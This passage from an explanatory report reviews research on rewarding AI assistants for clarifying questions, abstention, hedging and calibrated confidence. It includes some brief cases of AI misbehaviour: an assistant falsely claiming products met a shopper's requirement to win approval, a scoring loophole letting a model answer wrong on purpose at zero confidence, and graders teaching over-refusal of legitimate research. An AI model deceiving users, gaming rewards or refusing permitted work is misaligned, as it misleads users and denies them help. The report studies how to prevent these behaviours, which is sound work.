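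Some of the benefit of asking probably comes from hints that real users couldn't give. The simulated users know the answer, whereas people who ask a factual question usually don't. The researchers discarded replies that contained the expected answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. On unambiguous questions, asking and training on outcomes raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9, almost as large a gain as on ambiguous ones.

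Even the best score is low, partly because a model may still be unable to answer correctly after the user clarifies the question. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise identifies answering after clarification as the remaining bottleneck.

### Why outcomes still need averaging

Suppose 70% of the people who send a request mean one thing by it and 30% mean another. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an extra turn subtracts 0.1. An assistant that answers the likelier reading averages 0.7. An assistant that first asks which reading the user means gets everyone the right answer one turn later, so it averages 0.9. But 70% of users would still prefer the direct answer, even after seeing how both conversations turn out, because it gives them the same result sooner.

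The value of a clarifying question is the difference between the best result the assistant can expect with the user's reply and the best it can expect without it. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write this as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h],$$

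where $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the question, $o$ is the user's reply and $U(y)$ is the value of the result $y$. In the example, the question is worth $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, which is three times the cost of the extra turn.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem with votes by averaging accuracy over users. But their method can make the opposite mistake, because it counts each annotated reading equally, however common it is, and uses the extra turn only to break ties. With two readings, the direct answer therefore scores 0.5 and a good question scores 1, whether users are split 70/30 or 95/5 between them.

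| Users who mean the likelier reading | Average value of answering | Average value of asking | Better on average | Winner by majority vote | Winner by accuracy, with one simulated user per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.9 | Ask | Answer | Ask |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.9 | Ask | Answer | Ask |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | Answer | Answer | Ask |
| 100% (only one reading) | 1.00 | 0.9 | Answer | Answer | Answer |

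To get every row right, a developer would have to weight each interpretation by how often users mean it and subtract a penalty for the extra turn.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had earlier also used simulated conversations to teach a model to ask questions. One model played a user with a hidden persona, while GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote an ideal answer to the user's request. The assistant, a version of Mistral 7B, held ten conversations of up to three turns for each request and persona. The researchers trained it on the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, then repeated the process. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

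Rewarding an assistant for asking useful questions doesn't guarantee a useful conversation. When Andukuri and colleagues trained their assistant only on questions, the conversations still made the ideal answer more probable, but the assistant became worse at writing answers itself, so it had to be trained on answers too.

*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) extended the method by also training on the worst of the ten conversations, as the rejected half of a DPO pair. It reports a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods, again in simulated conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge.

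These methods reward the assistant for what it learns about the user but don't subtract anything for the user's time. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, include both. They score a reply $m$ by simulating how the conversation might continue and averaging

$$R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{judge}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1)$$

over the simulated futures. $R_{\text{task}}$ measures success at the task, such as whether a program passes its tests. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, and the last term penalizes length.

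In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks about the user's preferences first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the evaluation included two simulated future turns, the question scored much higher.

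The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on writing, programming and mathematics, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. They compared the trained model with the same base model prompted to ask questions. Training with online DPO raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 13% and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. It also shortened conversations by 8–18%, depending on the task.

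The trained model also asks more needless questions. On a separate test of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the base model, and in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. Herlihy and colleagues estimate that 23% of ordinary requests lack critical information. If that is right, and the model behaved the same way on ordinary requests, it would ask about 84 more useful questions and 139 more needless ones per 1,000 requests. The extra questions would be worthwhile if a useful question helped the user more than about 1.7 times as much as a needless one inconvenienced them.

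### Feedback after the consequences

Raters who know the outcome can also catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see each product's features and prices. A simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant to find out which products met it. In standard RLHF, the customer compared two conversations right after deciding what to buy. In the researchers' method, hindsight simulation, the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before comparing the conversations.

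The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant can't improve it by raising the customer's hopes. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions did.

The researchers then tested both kinds of model with 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. The value of a decision was 0 for buying nothing, –1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on its price.

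| Measure | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | –0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' immediate ratings barely distinguished the two models, although one led to much worse purchases. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters when users can't check what an assistant tells them. But there were only ten scenarios, and a product's listed features are enough to tell whether it meets the requirement. For a medical or legal question, the developer may not know what outcome to simulate.

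The hedge loses 90% of comparisons even when raters know which answers are wrong. For hindsight to help, raters would also have to report how much each outcome mattered.

For cautious refusals, the developer would also have to simulate the harm to other people, which requires the same estimates of misuse as before. None of these studies tested refusals of dangerous requests.

### How far can developers trust simulated users?

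Developers simulate users because training on outcomes takes many conversations. M R and colleagues trained an assistant on 290 requests, using 256 conversations per training step for up to 300 steps, or as many as 76,800 conversations in total. Wu and colleagues simulated three continuations of the conversation, each up to two turns long, for every reply they scored, so each reply required up to 12 more messages before any judging.

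Simulated users are often easier to work with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The simulators cooperated too readily, rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with real users. An assistant trained with such simulators could learn to expect a clear and patient answer to almost every question it asks.

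*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English, so an assistant trained with them could learn to ask questions that suit some groups better than others.

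Training a user simulator on real users' messages can make it more useful. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulators. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat. AI judges scored the resulting conversations from 0 to 100.

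| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| After training with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| After training with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants did equally well with the role-playing user, but the one trained with it lost much of its advantage with the more realistic user. A developer who tested an assistant only on its training simulator would miss this weakness. Using a larger model to play the user didn't reliably help, but fine-tuning a larger model on real messages did.

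Making simulated users more difficult isn't enough to make them useful for training. M R and colleagues trained one assistant with users who answered every question and another with users who could lose patience. When both assistants were tested with impatient users, the second recovered slightly less of the missing information (66% against 69%). *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that use tools. Agents trained with users whose replies were incomplete served such users no better than agents trained with users whose replies were complete.

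Developers can also train the simulator itself, but it may learn shortcuts. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns that a simulator rewarded for covering its whole task can put everything into its first message, which would leave the assistant nothing to ask about. To prevent this, the method also rewards natural behavior.

### Do the gains hold with real people?

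The evidence from real users is encouraging but mixed. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the base model, the assistant trained on simulated futures raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with it than with the model that was only prompted to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Some participants complained that the trained assistant made them repeat information.

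Suh and colleagues followed a similar procedure with 283 people but found no benefit from training with a role-playing user, the kind of simulator Wu and colleagues had used. The assistant trained this way won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, while the one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%.

The two studies used different models and rewards, so the simulator may not explain why their results differ. They also measured success differently. In the earlier study, each participant worked with one assistant and rated the finished document and the interaction. In the later one, participants saw two replies side by side at every turn and picked one before the conversation continued. Participants could pick a finished draft over a useful clarifying question, so that study's win rates may understate the benefit of training on whole conversations.

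M R and colleagues measured results more directly in a preregistered study with 76 people. Participants saw a picture and tried to get an image generator to reproduce it. An assistant asked them questions until they chose to stop. The assistant was trained with simulated users and rewarded for each missing detail it recovered. Each participant did three rounds with this assistant and three with the untrained version.

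| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant nearly doubled the improvement in the image while asking for fewer replies, although people had to read and write more. The similarity scores come from an AI model rather than the participants, so they don't show whether people were more satisfied. The task was also unusual because users had a fixed target they could check at any time.

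The user study didn't test whether the assistant knows when to stop asking questions, because the participants decided that. In simulations where the assistant could decide when to stop, the trained versions usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing information than when they had to ask one question for each missing detail.

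## Can these behaviors be rewarded directly?

Developers can reward honest uncertainty directly when someone can check the answers. Small models trained this way state their confidence much more accurately, with little or no loss of correct answers. Clarifying questions and refusals are harder to reward because they usually have no answer key. Developers have to write rules for them and estimate who sends a request and why. Later training on side-by-side comparisons could undo some of the gain.

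### Making "I don't know" pay

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for tests that makes it worthwhile to abstain when unsure. The instructions state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

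$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer that is 60% likely to be right then scores $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% the average is +0.2, so it should answer.

Ordinary grading, which rewards guessing, corresponds to $t = 0$. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair reply that contains made-up facts.

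They want the instructions to state the threshold because the right penalty depends on the application. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers less often does best under some penalties, and one that answers more often does best under others. Stating it lets a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. They also want the rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test wouldn't change what those benchmarks reward.

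The same rule works for the hedge. Compared with the hedged version, a plain answer gains 1 unit when it is right and loses 20 when it is wrong. A penalty of 20 corresponds to $t = 20/21$, or 95.2%, so the assistant should hedge whenever its answer is more than 4.8% likely to be wrong. This is the correct break-even point, and it doesn't depend on raters preferring the hedge, but the developer has to know that a mistake is about 20 times as bad as a needless warning.

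Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, described earlier, has five. An illustrative scoring that keeps OpenAI's order would give a plain right answer 25 units, a hedged right answer 24, no answer 22, a hedged wrong answer 20 and a plain wrong answer 0.

| Chance that the answer is right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | No answer | Best choice |
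|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 24.75 | 23.96 | 22 | Plain |
| 90% | 22.5 | 23.6 | 22 | Hedged |
| 60% | 15 | 22.4 | 22 | Hedged |
| 30% | 7.5 | 21.2 | 22 | None |

With these values, the assistant should answer plainly above 95.2%, hedge between 50% and 95.2%, and abstain below 50%. Different values in the same order would move both boundaries, so a developer who knows only the ranking can't tell when the assistant should hedge.

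### Do models follow a stated threshold?

So far, telling a model the scoring rule hasn't been enough to make it follow the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Some prompts stated only the rule, while others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 questions.

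| Method | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule plus the line about abstaining | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Threshold applied outside the model | 54% | 83% | 96% |

The added line changed the models' behavior far more than the threshold did. The models abstained just as often when the rule called for much less caution, so the 91% is not good evidence that they were following it. With the rule alone, all 12 versions scored worse at $t = 0.75$ than a model that never answers.

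For the last row, Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability. A program then gave the answer only if that probability exceeded $t$. At $t = 0.5$ this clearly beat the added line, because it answered many more questions and was still right 71% of the time. At the higher thresholds the two methods scored about the same. The conversion didn't always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one dataset and applied it to another with $t = 0.75$, it scored worse than never answering.

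When Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, their decisions still barely depended on the threshold, so not knowing how likely they were to be right was only part of the problem.

Larger models respond more to the stated threshold, though not accurately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that GPT-4o abstains more often as the threshold rises, but is much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Moon also describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that never answers.

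Training on the rule helps somewhat. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds instead of two fixed this. However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both trained versions answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, where they otherwise answered 5% or fewer. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, did learn to beat the never-answer policy at 0.75.

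### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing a threshold in advance, a developer can train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Proper scoring rules are designed for this. They score a stated confidence against what happened, and the best average score goes to whoever states the true probability. The Brier score, for example, subtracts the squared distance between the stated confidence $q$ and the result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average penalty is

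$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $q = p$.

On its own, this reward has a loophole. A model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and pay no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding 1 point for a right answer. With honest confidence the average reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

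Some other proper scoring rules don't work in this combination. With the logarithmic score, which adds $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, an honest answer with 50% confidence earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. A model would score higher by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right.

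*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids this problem by separating the answer from the confidence. The model first writes an answer, which is excluded from training, and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. Only the confidence rating is rewarded, so the model can't raise its score by giving a worse answer.

Both groups trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. "Before" refers to a model trained only to be correct in Damani and colleagues' results, and to the model before their training in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' results.

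| Test | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error in points, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani: HotpotQA (used in training) | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Damani: average of six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Bani-Harouni: TriviaQA (used in training) | 63.1% → 63.1% | 34.6 → 2.3 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| Bani-Harouni: MedQA | 50.7% → 51.6% | 44.8 → 11.5 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
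| Bani-Harouni: CommonsenseQA | 68.6% → 71.6% | 28.2 → 29.3 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

The improvement in AUROC matters as much as the drop in calibration error. A model that is right 63% of the time could reach a calibration error of zero by giving 63% as its confidence in every answer, but readers would have no idea which answers to check, as with the assistant that hedged at random in an earlier example. These models learned to distinguish their better answers from their worse ones, and did so to some extent on subjects they hadn't trained on.

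The reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues instructed the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 9 points even without that reasoning.

The method also works for questions that nobody can answer yet, because events eventually settle them. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with several scoring rules and tested them on 965 new forecasting questions. Every trained version had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the original model. A developer could use this method to reward uncertainty about elections or product launches, where a rater comparing two replies could only guess which was better.

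An assistant still has to use its confidence to decide whether to hedge. With the stakes in the hedging example, it should hedge when its confidence is below 95.2%, which falls between 9 and 10 on Bani-Harouni and colleagues' scale. Small errors near the top of the scale can therefore cause significant losses. If the assistant states 97% when its true chance is 90%, it will answer without hedging and lose the reader 1.1 units per question, even though its confidence is only 7 points too high.

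### Correcting the score inside RLHF

Both methods require knowing whether an answer is right. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favor replies that state high confidence, regardless of their quality, and developed two corrections that need only ordinary preference data.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each preference pair becomes four replies, with the chosen and rejected replies each appearing once with a high confidence score and once with a low one. The reward model learns to rate the chosen reply higher with the high score and the rejected reply higher with the low one.

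The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It first removes the confidence statement and scores the bare reply, which gives $\hat r$. It then compares this score with a running average of recent scores, $\bar r$, and sets the reward to

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence works like a bet that the reply is better than average. If the reply scores 1 point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence removes one. If it scores 1 point below, the effects are reversed.

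Leng and colleagues tested both on two models. The first three results columns below show Llama 3 8B's averages over six question-answering tests, which it answered without writing out its reasoning. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure the general quality of its replies.

| Training | Calibration error (points) | AUROC | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 41.1 | 0.55 | 54.1% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
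| PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 45.9 | 0.51 | 53.8% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 37.5 | 0.56 | 54.4% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 33.4 | 0.54 | 53.6% | 7.87 | 13.7 |

The second row is good evidence that the reward model's bias does harm. That run used the same prompts as PPO-M but an uncorrected reward model, and the stated confidence became almost useless. Both corrections reduced the calibration error without much effect on the general quality of replies. But AUROC hardly changed compared with ordinary PPO, so in this setting the corrections mostly made the model less confident overall and didn't make it much better at recognizing its mistakes.

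Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tried both corrections on TriviaQA. The calibration errors were 32.6 points for PPO-M and 36.1 for PPO-C, compared with 34.6 for their untrained model and 2.3 for their own method.

A likely reason for the gap is that preference labels are a poor substitute for correctness. If raters choose a persuasive wrong answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to favor high confidence in that answer, and PPO-C rewards the assistant for expressing it. Both methods remove a bias toward confident wording but keep the raters' mistakes. The correction by Fein and colleagues, which removes the hedging direction from a reward model, has the same limit.

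### Writing rules for the reward

For behaviors without an answer key, a developer can list what a good reply should do and have a model check each reply against the list. A rule-based reward turns those checks into points, which can be added to the reward model's score. The developer, rather than the raters, then decides how much each behavior is worth.

For the hedge, the right number of points follows from the stakes. When raters know which answers are wrong and the reward model can recognize how hard a question is, the hedge's score relative to the plain answer is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is now the share of wrong answers. Adding a bonus of $b$ points makes the hedge score higher when

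$$\frac{p}{1-p} > e^{-b}.$$

With $b = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$, this happens at error rates above 4.8%, which is exactly the break-even point. In this simple case, a fixed bonus can therefore remove the bias completely if it equals the logarithm of how many times worse a mistake is than a needless hedge.

The size of the bonus strongly affects how often the assistant hedges. With 2 points, it hedges only when more than 12% of answers are wrong. With 5 points, it hedges whenever more than 0.7% are wrong, so it adds warnings to many answers that readers could safely rely on. The right bonus also depends on the topic. If a wrong answer about a drug dose is 200 times as bad as a needless warning, the right bonus is 5.3 points, while for movie trivia it may be close to zero. And if the reward model penalizes hedging more than the raters did, the developer has to add more points to cancel the extra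 penalty.

Written guidance can make these distinctions more precisely than a single bonus. For example, a grader that followed OpenAI's Model Spec would reward the assistant for asking a question before writing the Valentine's card, but not before answering about colleges in Rochester. A rule that rewarded every question would teach the assistant to ask too many.

In 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which evaluates whether the reply to a risky request is safe instead of only whether to accept the request. The model should help as much as it safely can, so it has options besides full compliance and refusal. To see why this could work better than votes, suppose a reward multiplies a reply's helpfulness by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1.

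| Reply to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General information, with a clear statement of what it leaves out | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The person asking would probably still vote for the full answer, but it gets no reward here because harm to others is scored separately and the requester's satisfaction can't offset it. The flat refusal also gets little reward, which gives the model an incentive to find a safe way to help. But the safety score has to be accurate. A grader that gives 0 to a harmless answer about proteins will teach the model to refuse to help with legitimate research, and the over-refusals described earlier suggest that such mistakes are common in specialized fields.

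### Judging a policy instead of a reply

When Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, it changes the question that a judgment answers. A comparison asks which of two replies is better for the person reading them. A policy-level judgment asks which way of responding does the most good across everyone who might send the message. The value of responding in a certain way, $a$, is

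$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[u_i(a) + e_i(a)\big],$$

where $w_i$ is the share of senders of type $i$, $u_i$ is the benefit to such a sender, and $e_i$ is the effect on everyone else. Votes by self-interested senders leave out $e_i$ and show only which reply has the higher $u_i$, not by how much. In the earlier example of an ambiguous request, a policy-level judge would choose the clarifying question that 70% of users vote against.

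Like a rater, a grader who sees only the message has to guess who else sends it. Suppose one sender in 1,000 would use an answer to do 2,000 units of harm, and a refusal prevents all of that harm but deprives each legitimate user of 1 unit of benefit. Refusing then does about 1 unit of net good per request, but if the share is one in 5,000, it does about 0.6 units of net harm. The grader would have trouble telling these two cases apart from the request alone, so the judgment would depend mostly on how suspicious the grader is in general.

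Developers have better evidence than the grader does. They have records of misuse, and they could use people's follow-up messages to estimate how often people intend each reading of a request. They could also let the model use more of the conversation. If a system prompt establishes that the users are hospital staff, the imagined 1,000 senders are a different group, and the model may be right to fully answer a request it should decline elsewhere.

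Rewards for calibrated confidence also evaluate a policy rather than a single reply, although they don't require imagining senders. It takes many answers to check whether 70% was the right confidence to state, because about 700 of every 1,000 answers given with that confidence should be right. A scoring rule applied to many answers can therefore distinguish an assistant that hedges on hard questions from one that hedges at random, which a comparison of two replies can't do.

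### When the answer key is wrong

Rewards for abstention and confidence depend on the program that marks answers right or wrong. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA training required an exact match with the reference answer, while Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its words overlapped enough with an accepted one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an exact-match test can mark a valid answer wrong because it isn't on the list of accepted ones. Moon checked 240 replies by hand. A text-matching program agreed with the checked labels on 83.8% of them, and a language model used as the grader agreed on 97.1%.

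Such errors change what the model learns. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then passes only 72% of the time, so at $t = 0.75$ its average score falls from +0.2 to −0.12, and the model learns to abstain when it should answer. A grader that accepts wrong answers teaches overconfidence. If the grader were a reward model, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest for open-ended tasks, the stated confidence would predict the reward model's approval, which would reintroduce the problems of comparisons.

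Long replies raise a further difficulty. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as wrong if it contains even one falsehood, though they note that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the whole biography is correct only 67% of the time. That is below a threshold of $t = 0.75$, so the model should write nothing. A developer could avoid this by scoring each claim separately, so the model keeps the claims it is sure of and flags or drops the others.

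Penalties can also make a model stop answering early in training. If it is right half the time and $t$ is 0.75, it loses 1 point per question on average by answering, while abstaining scores zero. It may learn to abstain on every question before it learns which of its answers are reliable, and from then on it gets no feedback on its answers. Moon cites research showing that reinforcement learning with an option to abstain can collapse this way.

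### Does later comparison training undo the gain?

None of these studies trained a model to be calibrated and then trained it on comparisons to see whether it stayed calibrated. The closest evidence is Moon's comparison of training stages in four open models. Between supervised fine-tuning and the preference stage, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four models, by an average of 9.3 points, while accuracy hardly changed.

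Two details make this less alarming. Adjusting one number that controls how concentrated the model's probabilities are removed nearly all of the difference, so the models had kept most of their information about which answers were reliable. Their scores under the stated abstention rule also improved in the same stage. But these models hadn't previously been trained for calibration with a special reward, so the results don't show whether the effects of such training would last.

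The formula for the effect of optimization suggests that a calibrated assistant may not stay calibrated when it is later trained on comparisons, unless the penalty for drifting from its starting point is strong. Suppose the assistant hedges in 95% of its replies to questions where 10% of answers are wrong, and the reward model scores hedged replies 2.2 points lower. With perfect optimization, the share of hedged replies falls to 68% when the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, is 1, to 19% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to practically zero at $\beta = 0.1$.

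Running the confidence reward last would avoid this, but might damage behavior learned from the comparisons. A developer could also use both signals in the same stage, as Leng and colleagues did when they added requests for confidence to a quarter of their single-turn training prompts. Each update then balances the two signals, so the final behavior depends on their relative weights rather than their order.
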